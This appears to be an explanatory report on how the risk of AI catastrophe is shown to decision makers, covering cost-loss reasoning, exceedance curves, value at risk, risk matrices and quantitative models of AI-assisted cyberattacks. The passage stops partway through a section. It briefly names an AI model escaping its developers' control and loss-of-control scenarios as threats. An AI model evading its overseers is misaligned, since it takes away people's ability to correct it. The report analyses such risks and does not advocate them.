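# How the risk of AI catastrophe is presented to decision makers

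## What does a decision maker need to know about a rare catastrophe?

Some harms from advanced AI are unlikely in any given year but would be disastrous if they happened. A model might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, help criminals shut down a power grid, or escape its developers' control. Nobody has long records of such events, yet companies and governments must decide how much to spend on preventing them and when to hold a model back. They usually decide from a summary prepared by specialists, which may be a graph, a coloured grid, a list of dangerous abilities, or a phrase such as "very low risk". Older industries that face rare disasters, such as nuclear power and aviation, have used such summaries for decades.

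Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. General business standards use the word more broadly, for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the safety meaning for AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, because the main aim in managing AI risk is to protect people. Tail risk is the risk from very unlikely and very severe outcomes, which lie at the far end, or tail, of a probability distribution. Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

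### Who decides, and between what

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), much of the danger could come from a small number of decisions inside a few companies, especially whether to start a large training run and whether to release the finished model. Executives make these decisions, sometimes with their boards, and any decision to go ahead means accepting some risk. In the paper's example, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. Most leading developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

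Besides releasing or withholding a model, a company can limit who uses it or delay its development or use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage, so a company can give its own staff access to a model without releasing it to the public. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

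OpenAI used several of these options with one model in about a month. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused some work and slowed its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. By September it had run more tests, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the company's Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding required stronger safeguards. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company still planned a broad release, but with the full cyber capabilities open only to a limited group of testers.

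Regulators and ministers can set legal limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much, because the public bears the harm. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments said they would identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier AI become severe unless mitigated. As of January 2026, no single authoritative set of thresholds existed, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). In the United States, AI legislation has largely stalled, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. For now, companies therefore make most of the decisions about rare catastrophes.

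### An invented case

An example with invented figures illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that in any year a model may cause one of three events.

| Event | Deaths | Probability in a year | Expected deaths a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.2 | 2% |
| B | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 16% |
| C | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 82% |

The expected loss is 12.2 deaths a year, but no actual year looks like that. About 98 years in 100 pass with no event, and about 95 in 100 events are A. Event C would happen once in 100,000 years on average, yet it accounts for 82% of the expected deaths. An executive who ignored anything rarer than 1 in 1,000 would count only 2.2 of the 12.2 expected deaths.

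A board could learn almost nothing about the probability of C from thirty years without it. The chance of such a record is 99.97%, and it would still be 99.7% if the true probability were ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000. Yet the higher probability would raise the expected loss from 12.2 deaths a year to 102.2. People might eventually notice that an estimate for A was wrong, but for C they depend on whatever estimate they are given and how it is presented.

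### What a precaution is worth

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for turning a probability into a decision. Take a precaution that costs K and fully prevents a loss of L, and let p be the probability that the loss would otherwise happen. Someone who buys the precaution pays K for certain. Someone who goes without pays nothing most of the time and L with probability p, which averages out at p times L. Buying is therefore cheaper on average when K is less than pL, or, dividing both sides by L, when

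p > K/L.

In *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts advises users of its forecasts to follow the cost-loss rule, which is to protect themselves whenever the probability of the event is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. For instance, if the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* would have the user act once the forecast probability passes 0.1.

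Applying the rule to deaths requires a price per life, which many people dislike but government economists use routinely. At 10 million dollars per life, event A is a loss of 100 million dollars with a probability of 1 in 50, so preventing it is worth up to 2 million dollars a year. Preventing B is worth up to 20 million, and preventing C up to 100 million. That price is on the low side by current American practice. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives 14.2 million dollars for analyses with a base year of 2025, which would raise the three ceilings to about 2.8, 28 and 142 million dollars. The ranking of the events and the ratios between them stay the same.

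Suppose the company can buy a precaution for 50 million dollars a year. If it protects against A, K/L is one half, far above A's probability of 1 in 50, so the company should decline. If it protects against C, the loss is 10 trillion dollars, so K/L is 1 in 200,000. The probability of C is twice that, so the company should pay. A reader who considered only the likelihoods would make the wrong decision in both cases, because A is far more likely than C.

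Precautions seldom prevent a loss entirely. One that lowers the probability of a loss is worth the reduction in probability multiplied by L, so a safeguard that halved the chance of C would be worth up to 50 million dollars a year, and one that instead held its death toll to 100,000 would be worth up to 90 million. A decision maker therefore needs to compare the risk with a given safeguard to the risk without it, and a description of the current danger is not enough for that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to describing AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the size of the risk. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in the view that careful companies should go on building, but the point about the dice holds regardless of who makes it.

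The cost side also includes more than an engineering budget. A company that delays loses revenue and perhaps its lead, and everyone else goes without whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Someone has to include at least rough estimates of these losses in K before applying the rule.

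### Is the average the right guide?

The main objection to this is that averages suit losses that are frequent and recoverable. A highway department that salts the roads on every doubtful night will see its costs and savings even out over a few winters, but nobody will see that happen with C. For a rare event, the typical swing in losses (the standard deviation) is much larger than the expected loss. For C in a single year, it is about 316 times as large.

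*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that, even in a simple weather setting, minimising the average loss and avoiding extreme losses require different warning levels. In its example, a hazard such as a freezing day strikes one day in 30, a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, and the user has a month of imperfect daily forecasts. A user who wants the lowest average loss should set the warning level so that false alarms occur on about 8% of the days when nothing happens. A user who wants to limit losses in bad months should accept false alarms on 23% of those days. The gap widens as events get rarer. Someone who mainly fears the worst outcome should therefore take precautions on weaker evidence than the cost-loss rule requires. However, the example assumes a known frequency and a loss of fixed size, and AI developers have neither.

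The size of L raises a deeper problem. A price per life comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Multiplying it by a million treats C as 100,000 separate copies of A. But a catastrophe on that scale could also wreck the hospitals, governments and supply chains that people need to recover, and one that ended civilisation would leave nobody to recover and no future generations. It is hard to put a dollar figure on that loss. Ziosi and colleagues similarly consider cost-benefit analysis in general poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty and bad at handling harms that are hard to measure.

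These are good reasons to doubt that 100 million dollars a year is the right ceiling for C, but a decision maker still needs the two numbers behind it. American aviation rules cap the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Neither rule weighs costs against an average loss as the cost-loss rule does, but both require an estimate of how likely a specified harm is. If a government forbade any AI model with more than a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing a million people, the illustrative model would be forbidden whatever its safeguards cost, because its risk is ten times that limit. The cost-loss rule would let it run if C exceeded 100 million dollars a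 year. The two rules give different answers, but both use the same estimates of one million deaths and a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000.

Even a pure worst-case rule, which is meant to ignore probability and guard against the most terrible outcome, requires a crude judgment of likelihood. People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any product, so somebody must first decide which ones are credible enough to guard against. Robust decision making, a method from climate planning that Ziosi and colleagues mention as a candidate for decisions under deep uncertainty, has planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that does tolerably in most of them. The method doesn't need a single exact probability, but it does need some view of which futures are plausible and how bad each would be.

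### Four formats and a test

Specialists present likelihood and severity to decision makers in four main ways. An exceedance curve shows, for each size of loss, the yearly probability of a loss at least that large. A risk matrix is a grid that sorts risks into bands of likelihood and impact. A capability threshold describes an ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt once a model has it (a risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of harm directly). A statement of probability gives likelihood in words, such as "very low", or numbers, such as 1 in 100,000.

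Ziosi and colleagues list among unsolved problems how to present estimates of AI risk in a way that people can interpret and use, without hiding the uncertainty. A fair test of any format is whether it preserves the differences that should change the decision and whether readers perceive them.

One can check by logic alone whether a description preserves the differences between events. One developer's framework defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that definition only partial credit as a statement of how much risk the company will accept, and asked for a more specific figure than "thousands". The illustrative case supports this criticism, because events B and C both count as severe harm, and a minister who heard only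 that label could not tell that preventing C is worth five times as much as preventing B.

Only observation can show whether readers perceive a difference. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, point out that the cost-loss rule prescribes how people should respond to a forecast, not how they actually do. They add a compliance rate, q, the probability that someone who receives a warning acts on it. The expected cost after a warning is then qK + (1 − q)pL. Suppose preventing B costs 5 million dollars a year (K), against an expected loss of 20 million (pL). If the company always acts on the warning, the cost is 5 million. If executives find the warning unconvincing half the time and don't act on it, the expected cost is 12.5 million, even though the estimate behind the warning was correct.

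## What does an exceedance curve show, and can people read it?

Insurers draw exceedance curves for hurricanes, and safety engineers draw them for chemical plants and reactors. The exceedance curve keeps the most information of the four formats because it shows both likelihood and severity across the whole range of outcomes. But many people misread the scales engineers use for it, and nobody has the data to draw the curve with confidence for the most severe AI outcomes.

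### Building the curve

The easiest way to draw the curve for the illustrative case is to start with the worst event and work backwards. Only C kills a million people, so the probability of at least a million deaths in a year is C's own, 0.001%. B and C both kill at least 2,000, and their probabilities add up to 0.101%. All three events kill at least 10, which gives 2.101%. (Simple addition works because the case allows only one event a year.)

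| Deaths in a year | Events that count | Yearly probability | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | A, B and C | 2.101% | 48 years |
| At least 2,000 | B and C | 0.101% | 990 years |
| At least 1,000,000 | C | 0.001% | 100,000 years |

On a graph, these numbers form a staircase. The curve is flat at 2.101% up to 10 deaths, at 0.101% from there to 2,000, and at 0.001% from there to a million, where it ends. A real hazard could kill almost any number of people, so its curve slopes down more smoothly.

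The area under the staircase equals the expected loss. The staircase is 2.101% high over the first 10 deaths, 0.101% over the next 1,990, and 0.001% over the remaining 998,000. Multiplying each width by its height gives 0.21, 2.01 and 9.98, which add up to the 12.2 expected deaths a year. Most of the area is in the long, thin strip on the right.

Nobody could see that strip on an ordinary graph. If the graph were 20 centimetres wide and ended at a million deaths, event B would sit 0.4 millimetres from the left edge. Engineers therefore use logarithmic axes, on which each equal step multiplies the value by ten, so the distance from 10 deaths to 100 is the same as the distance from 100,000 to a million. All three events then fit comfortably on the page, but the area under the curve is no longer proportional to expected deaths. The stretch from 2,000 deaths to a million is only slightly wider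 than the stretch from 10 to 2,000, although it accounts for about five times as many expected deaths.

The last column of the table restates each probability as a return period, which is one divided by the yearly probability. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year. It doesn't come at regular intervals, and someone who lives in its path for 30 years has a 26% chance of seeing at least one. *Expressing Flood Likelihood* (Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn, 2018) compared return periods with percentages and found that return periods encouraged people to think a flood was "due" when none had come for a long time. Someone who made the same mistake about event B would think it unlikely to happen in the next nine centuries, although it is equally likely in every year.

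Return periods have a further problem for AI, because the technology changes quickly. A river behaves much the same from one decade to the next, apart from slow changes in climate and land use, but AI developers replace their models every few months. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, warns that improvements in AI can suddenly shift the probabilities of harm. A return period of 100,000 years for event C therefore gives only the chance for this year, 1 in 100,000, which may have changed by the year after next.

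### Drawing a limit on the graph

When the losses are deaths, engineers call the graph an F-N curve, because it plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and check whether a site's curve crosses it. The usual limit has the form

F = k / N^a,

which is a straight line with a slope of −a on logarithmic axes. The constant k sets how strict the limit is overall, and a sets how much stricter it becomes for bigger accidents. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer.

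Britain's limit comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Under HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which was written for inspectors of chemical sites and has since been withdrawn, extended this single point to other death tolls by assuming a slope of −1, which makes k equal to 0.01. The best-known limit with a slope of −2 is the guide value that Dutch planners long used for hazardous sites, with k equal to 0.001.

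| Deaths | Illustrative case | HSE's point, extended at slope −1 | Dutch guide value, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 2,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 4 billion |
| At least 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

The illustrative case fails both tests at every point. It is about five times over the limit at HSE's own figure of 50 deaths. It is 21 times over the extended line at 10 deaths, 202 times over at 2,000 and 1,000 times over at a million. Because the excess over the extended line grows with the death toll, the line at least draws attention to C.

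Neither the HSE line nor the Dutch line was meant for a risk like AI catastrophe. HSE took its figure from the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. It warns that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, say that industry widely uses the HSE document to set its risk boundaries, but industry here means fenced plants with a countable number of neighbours. At a million deaths, the Dutch formula gives a limit of 1 in 1,000 trillion a year. That is one event in about 70,000 times the age of the universe, and no evidence could show that a human activity meets such a standard.

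The choice of slope is also a moral judgment. A slope steeper than −1 treats one accident that kills 100 people as worse than 100 accidents that each kill one. Many people feel that way, and at very large scales the damage to hospitals and governments described earlier is a good reason to. HSE's inspectors became less sure, because researchers had questioned building such an aversion into the mathematics. Under their guidance, inspectors were to rely mainly on expected deaths, and HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only because many people might die together. So for a British chemical site, crossing the line started an argument about what the operator could reasonably do, but did not by itself force the operator to act.

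A limit line can also rank two risks in the wrong order, because the test checks each point on the curve separately instead of adding up the expected deaths. Suppose one site has one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and has a frequency of 1 in 4,000 a year. The site fails the HSE test, although its expected deaths are only 0.0125 a year. A second site has possible accidents that would kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people, and its curve just touches the extended line at all three numbers. It passes, although its expected deaths are 0.028 a year, more than twice as many.

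### What a single point hides

Busy people often ask for one number instead of a graph. For decades banks used value at risk, the level that losses should exceed only in a small, chosen share of periods. The 99% value at risk for the illustrative case is 10 deaths, because the chance of more than 10 deaths in a year is 0.101%, under 1%. A board given only this figure would see only the risk from event A, which accounts for 2% of the expected deaths.

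The 99% value at risk would also stay at 10 deaths if C became ten times as likely, or killed a billion people instead of a million. But it depends heavily on the percentage chosen. The value at risk is zero at 97.5%, 2,000 deaths at 99.9%, and a million only above 99.999%. Someone could therefore make the risk look small by choosing a lower percentage.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst periods. For the worst 1% of years in the illustrative case, C takes up 0.001 percentage points of that 1%, B takes up 0.1, and A fills the remaining 0.899. The average is

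(0.00001 × 1,000,000 + 0.001 × 2,000 + 0.00899 × 10) / 0.01 ≈ 1,209 deaths.

The same calculation would give 209 without C and 10,209 if C were ten times as likely. Expected shortfall therefore changes when the far end of the curve changes, as a decision maker worried about catastrophes needs it to.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed in 2012 to replace value at risk with expected shortfall in its capital rules for trading losses, and adopted the change in 2016. It did so because value at risk gave banks little reason to worry about how bad a loss beyond the cutoff might be. A trader could earn a small, steady income by promising to pay out in a rare disaster, and value at risk would barely change. The new rules use the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, which is 488 deaths in the illustrative case.

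A second flaw of value at risk is that it can be zero for each of two threats but large for the two combined. This could matter for AI, where developers often assess threats separately and so could report zero for each. If two independent threats each have a 0.9% yearly chance of killing 2,000 people, each has a 99% value at risk of zero. Together they have a 1.8% chance of killing at least 2,000, so their combined value at risk is 2,000.

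The Basel rules still use the old measure, value at risk, for checks against actual trading. Over a year of trading, a bank's losses should exceed a 99% daily value at risk on two or three days. Nobody could check the figure of 1,209 deaths this way. C alone contributes 1,000 of those deaths, so the figure's accuracy depends mostly on the estimate of C's probability.

### The Reactor Safety Study

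A curve can cause trouble when its far end comes from calculation, as American nuclear regulators learned in the 1970s. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), by a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jackson and colleagues say the study inspired them because it was the first large one to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex machine by breaking the failure into smaller events.

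The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers put a probability on each branch and multiply along the path. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the backup cooling fails once in 100 attempts, both happen together about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can then add up the paths that lead to each size of accident to get an exceedance curve, even if no such accident has ever happened.

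Multiplying the probabilities is only right if the backup's probability of failure takes the broken pipe into account. A fire that damages both systems makes the combination far more likely than 1 in 100,000. Such errors hardly affect the left end of a curve, where records of minor accidents can be used to correct them, but they can dominate the right end, because a catastrophe usually requires several protections to fail together.

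The study's executive summary put the curve for 100 reactors on the same graphs as curves for air crashes, fires, dam failures, earthquakes and other hazards. The reactor curve lay far below nearly all the others, at about the level of meteorites. This gave politicians who had to decide about nuclear power a very clear picture. But it also showed a curve based almost wholly on calculation beside curves based on long records of real disasters, as though both deserved similar trust. The main comparison also counted only early deaths. In the study's worst case, radiation would kill about 3,300 people early on and then cause about 1,500 fatal cancers a year for decades.

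After years of criticism, the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In its 1978 report, the group supported the general method and wanted regulators to use it more. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it was certain that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The group criticized the data, the statistics and the treatment of failures with a common cause. It also said that the executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

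The method remained in use, and nuclear regulators around the world now rely on it, mostly to find weak points in a plant and compare possible repairs. Those uses require the relative sizes of the numbers to be about right, but the graphs in the executive summary required the absolute numbers to be right at the end of the curve where the team had the least evidence.

### Can people read the graph?

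Experts have often doubted that people can read an exceedance curve. HSE later recalled that when Britain debated nuclear power in the 1980s, many specialists thought numerical risks were too difficult for most people to understand. HSE published its account anyway because it believed the public should have accurate information about important industrial risks.

Ibrekk and Morgan (1987), in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People*, tested nine ways of drawing an uncertain quantity on well-educated people without much technical training. One was the cumulative curve, an upside-down exceedance curve that shows the chance of a value no larger than each amount, instead of the chance of a larger one. The best display depended on the question. Readers can answer a question such as "how likely is more than this?" straight from the cumulative curve's axis, but the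 curve badly misled some people who had to estimate the average from it alone. Rusty knowledge of statistics did not help. They recommended drawing the cumulative curve together with the ordinary bell-type curve, with the average clearly marked on both.

The illustrative case shows why the average needs to be marked on the curve. Its expected loss of 12.2 deaths falls on the flat part of the staircase just past the first drop, and nothing in the curve's shape would lead a reader to pick that point.

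Their experiment did not test logarithmic axes, which make graphs harder to read. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, randomly assigned members of the Ecological Society of America to interpret graphs with either ordinary or logarithmic axes. On the survey's overall measure, 93% answered correctly with ordinary axes and 56% with logarithmic axes. Ecologists might be expected to be familiar with logarithmic axes, since 22% of the papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 contained at least one.

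Experience did not seem to help. *eschew logarithmic obfuscation*, an article by the researchers who ran the survey, reports no differences by age, gender or career stage. A journal had rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee misread its logarithmic axes. The referee thought that a scale from 1 to 100 metres ran from 10 metres to 10¹⁰⁰ metres.

The survey used ecological graphs, so its 56% figure may not hold for executives reading risk curves. Most executives probably see fewer logarithmic graphs than ecologists do, but they may have a specialist in the room to explain one. Two mistakes are likely. On logarithmic axes, C sits a little further from B than B does from A, so a reader who judges by distance will think C is somewhat worse than B, when it kills 500 times as many people. A tenfold rise in C's probability moves the end of the curve up by a single grid line,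 so the same reader may take it for a minor revision, although it would raise the expected deaths more than eightfold.

Some of this is easy to fix. The person who draws the graph can label each step with its death toll and probability, and put a table of expected deaths underneath. A line with a slope of −1 also helps, even if it isn't used as a limit, because every point on it has the same product of deaths and probability, and the product grows as points lie further above it. With the line added, C stands out clearly from A and B, but on the bare curve it does not.

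### Does AI have such curves?

The closest thing so far comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that wants AI companies to manage risk more like older industries do. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

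In their worked example, ransomware gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their computers and demand money. The inputs without AI are as follows.

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
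| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

Each number combines evidence and guesswork. To get ten gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 hackers or groups that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that roughly 200 of these are gangs of the right size and skill, 80 of those attack companies of this size, 32 of those both steal and encrypt data, and about 10 of those get in through a software flaw. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and chose 200 because they trusted the lowest estimate most.

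To succeed, the gang must complete nine steps, each of which could fail. It has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running its code, a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers, and so on through to encrypting the files. Multiplying the nine best guesses gives 6.4%. But the range for each step is wide, and the result would be about 0.1% using the lowest value for every step and about 43% using the highest.

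Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% success rate, carry out 128 successful attacks. At about $0.8 million each, the attacks cause $102 million in damage a year.

To account for AI, the team asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks in two tests of hacking skill. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware model. So that the method could scale, the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. The team then drew random values from the resulting ranges 100,000 times. With the simulated experts' answers and the best AI of October 2025, the yearly damage had a 5th percentile of $8.8 million, a most likely value of $103 million and a 95th percentile of $1.75 billion. For an AI able to solve all the tasks in the tests, the three figures were $30 million, $196 million and $2.9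 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger.

The range describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage, so the $1.75 billion is not a point on an exceedance curve and does not mean there is a 5% chance of a year at least that bad. In the illustrative case, the average is known to be 12.2 deaths a year. A graph of uncertainty about that average would show a single spike at 12.2, even though a million people die in one year out of 100,000. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. They also note that damage per attack probably has rare, enormous values that experts cannot easily take into account when asked for an average.

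A real exceedance curve would require simulating individual years. For each year, the computer would draw a number of attacks, determine which succeed, draw a separate loss for each success from a distribution that includes enormous losses, and add up the losses. The curve would show the share of many thousands of simulated years in which losses exceeded each amount. With 128 independent attacks a year, good and bad luck would partly cancel out. The terrible years would mostly come from something the attacks have in common, such as a flaw in software that thousands of companies use, or an AI model that makes every gang better at once.

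Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these connections is hard because even ten inputs form 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by tying the inputs to the same test scores, but they do not model attacks that succeed together.

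The models also leave out some risks. Murray and colleagues chose their nine scenarios partly because similar attacks had been common in the past. This is sensible for ransomware but excludes unprecedented attacks, which they say would need a different method. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that many present methods may give only a lower bound on the risk for this reason. A company wants to know that the risk is low enough before it releases a model, but a lower bound can only show that the risk is too high.

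Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes getting some of the missing numbers from insurance. The American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter thinks it should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could be very useful for the horizontal axis. Insurers know a lot about what it costs when a port closes or a power grid fails, and much of that cost doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI caused the failure. They know much less about how often an AI would cause such a failure. Terrorism is a fair comparison because it also involves adversaries who adapt, and it also has a short record of very large attacks.

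The probabilities at the far end of an AI curve would have to come from expert judgment, which is the main objection to drawing one. Modellers can test a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models have no such test, because the catastrophes have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. They suggest partial checks, such as seeing whether the answer changes a lot when one input changes, or whether several models built in different ways agree on which safeguard helps most. Passing these checks would show that a model is consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

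Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which is hard to do with a phrase like "serious risk". That is a good argument for building the models. In the ransomware example, anyone who thinks there are 40 gangs instead of 10 can change one input and see the estimated damage quadruple. The argument is weaker for showing a minister the finished curve, which does not display inputs such as the number of gangs. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet, and see more promise in comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. Anyone who does draw the whole curve could use a solid line for the part based on records and a dashed line for the part based on judgment, which would at least show the minister where the evidence stops. In the illustrative case, the dashed part would include event C and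 82% of the expected deaths.

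## What do risk matrices get right and wrong?

A risk matrix requires much less information than an exceedance curve. Assessors pick one scenario for each danger, choose a band for its likelihood and another for its impact, and mark it in the matching cell of a grid. The colours usually run from green, for rare and minor events, to red, for likely and severe ones. Hospitals, oil companies and governments use such grids, so a minister or executive has probably seen one. Risk matrices are easy to read, but they work worst for rare catastrophes, where they often put very different risks in the same cell and sometimes rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

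### How Britain builds its matrix

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* explains the method. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, for example, up to half the population falls ill. Panels of outside experts then challenge the assessment.

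Likelihood has five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and above 25%. These are the chances of an accident or natural hazard within five years, or of a malicious act within two years, because malicious threats change faster. Impact also has five bands, from minor to catastrophic. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, and base the band on the most severe consequences. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The 2026 edition covers 95 risks.

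Each risk is a single point on the grid, so the choice of scenario matters a great deal, and excluding extreme scenarios removes part of the tail before grading starts. An earlier internal guide, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), listed reasons for leaving out a risk, including a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years and a lack of evidence to assess it. Event C in the illustrative case, with a yearly probability of exactly 1 in 100,000, would only just qualify for inclusion. The guide also gave its cutoff as 0.00001%, which is actually 1 in 10 million.

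AI has no point of its own on the 2026 grid. The UK government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually does damage, like climate change or antimicrobial resistance. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 such risks by a different method. Officials responsible for sudden emergencies must also consider how AI could make those emergencies worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the existing register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and pointed to a separate AI risk register that includes loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

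There are good reasons to treat AI as something that affects many risks, but doing so means a minister cannot use the grid to compare an AI catastrophe with a pandemic. If AI doubled the chance of a biological attack from 0.05% to 0.1%, the attack would stay in the lowest band, so its point on the grid would not move.

### Three events on the grid

Placing the illustrative case on the British grid also requires the bands for deaths. The moderate band ends at 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. If the bands widen fivefold at each step, as the likelihood bands do, they would end at 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths, and anything above 1,000 would be catastrophic. Event A, with 10 deaths, would then score 2 for impact, while B and C would both score 5.

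The British guide plots the two scores without combining them, but many organisations multiply them to rank risks. The table shows the product twice, first with the chance of each event in one year and then with the five-year chance that the register uses for accidents.

| Event | Expected deaths a year | Impact score | Likelihood score, one year | Product | Likelihood score, five years | Product |
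|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 3 (2%) | 6 | 4 (9.6%) | 8 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1 (0.1%) | 5 | 2 (0.5%) | 10 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 1 (0.001%) | 5 | 1 (0.005%) | 5 |

With one-year figures, B and C share a cell and A outranks both, although A's expected loss is 50 times smaller than C's. With five-year figures, B moves to the top and C alone is last. The period can also depend on whether the event is deliberate. If B were an accident, the register would use its five-year chance, which falls in the second band. If terrorists caused B, the register would use its two-year chance of 0.1999%, which falls in the lowest band, even though the deaths and the yearly probability would be the same.

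The ranking goes wrong because the scores rise much more slowly than the likelihoods and death tolls they represent. A is 2,000 times as likely as C but scores only three times as high for likelihood. C kills 100,000 times as many people as A but scores only two and a half times as high for impact. The scores therefore understate C's lead in deaths far more than A's lead in likelihood.

### What the colours can promise

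In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out mathematical limits on how far a grid's colours can agree with expected loss, however carefully people fill in the grid. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the reasoning step by step.

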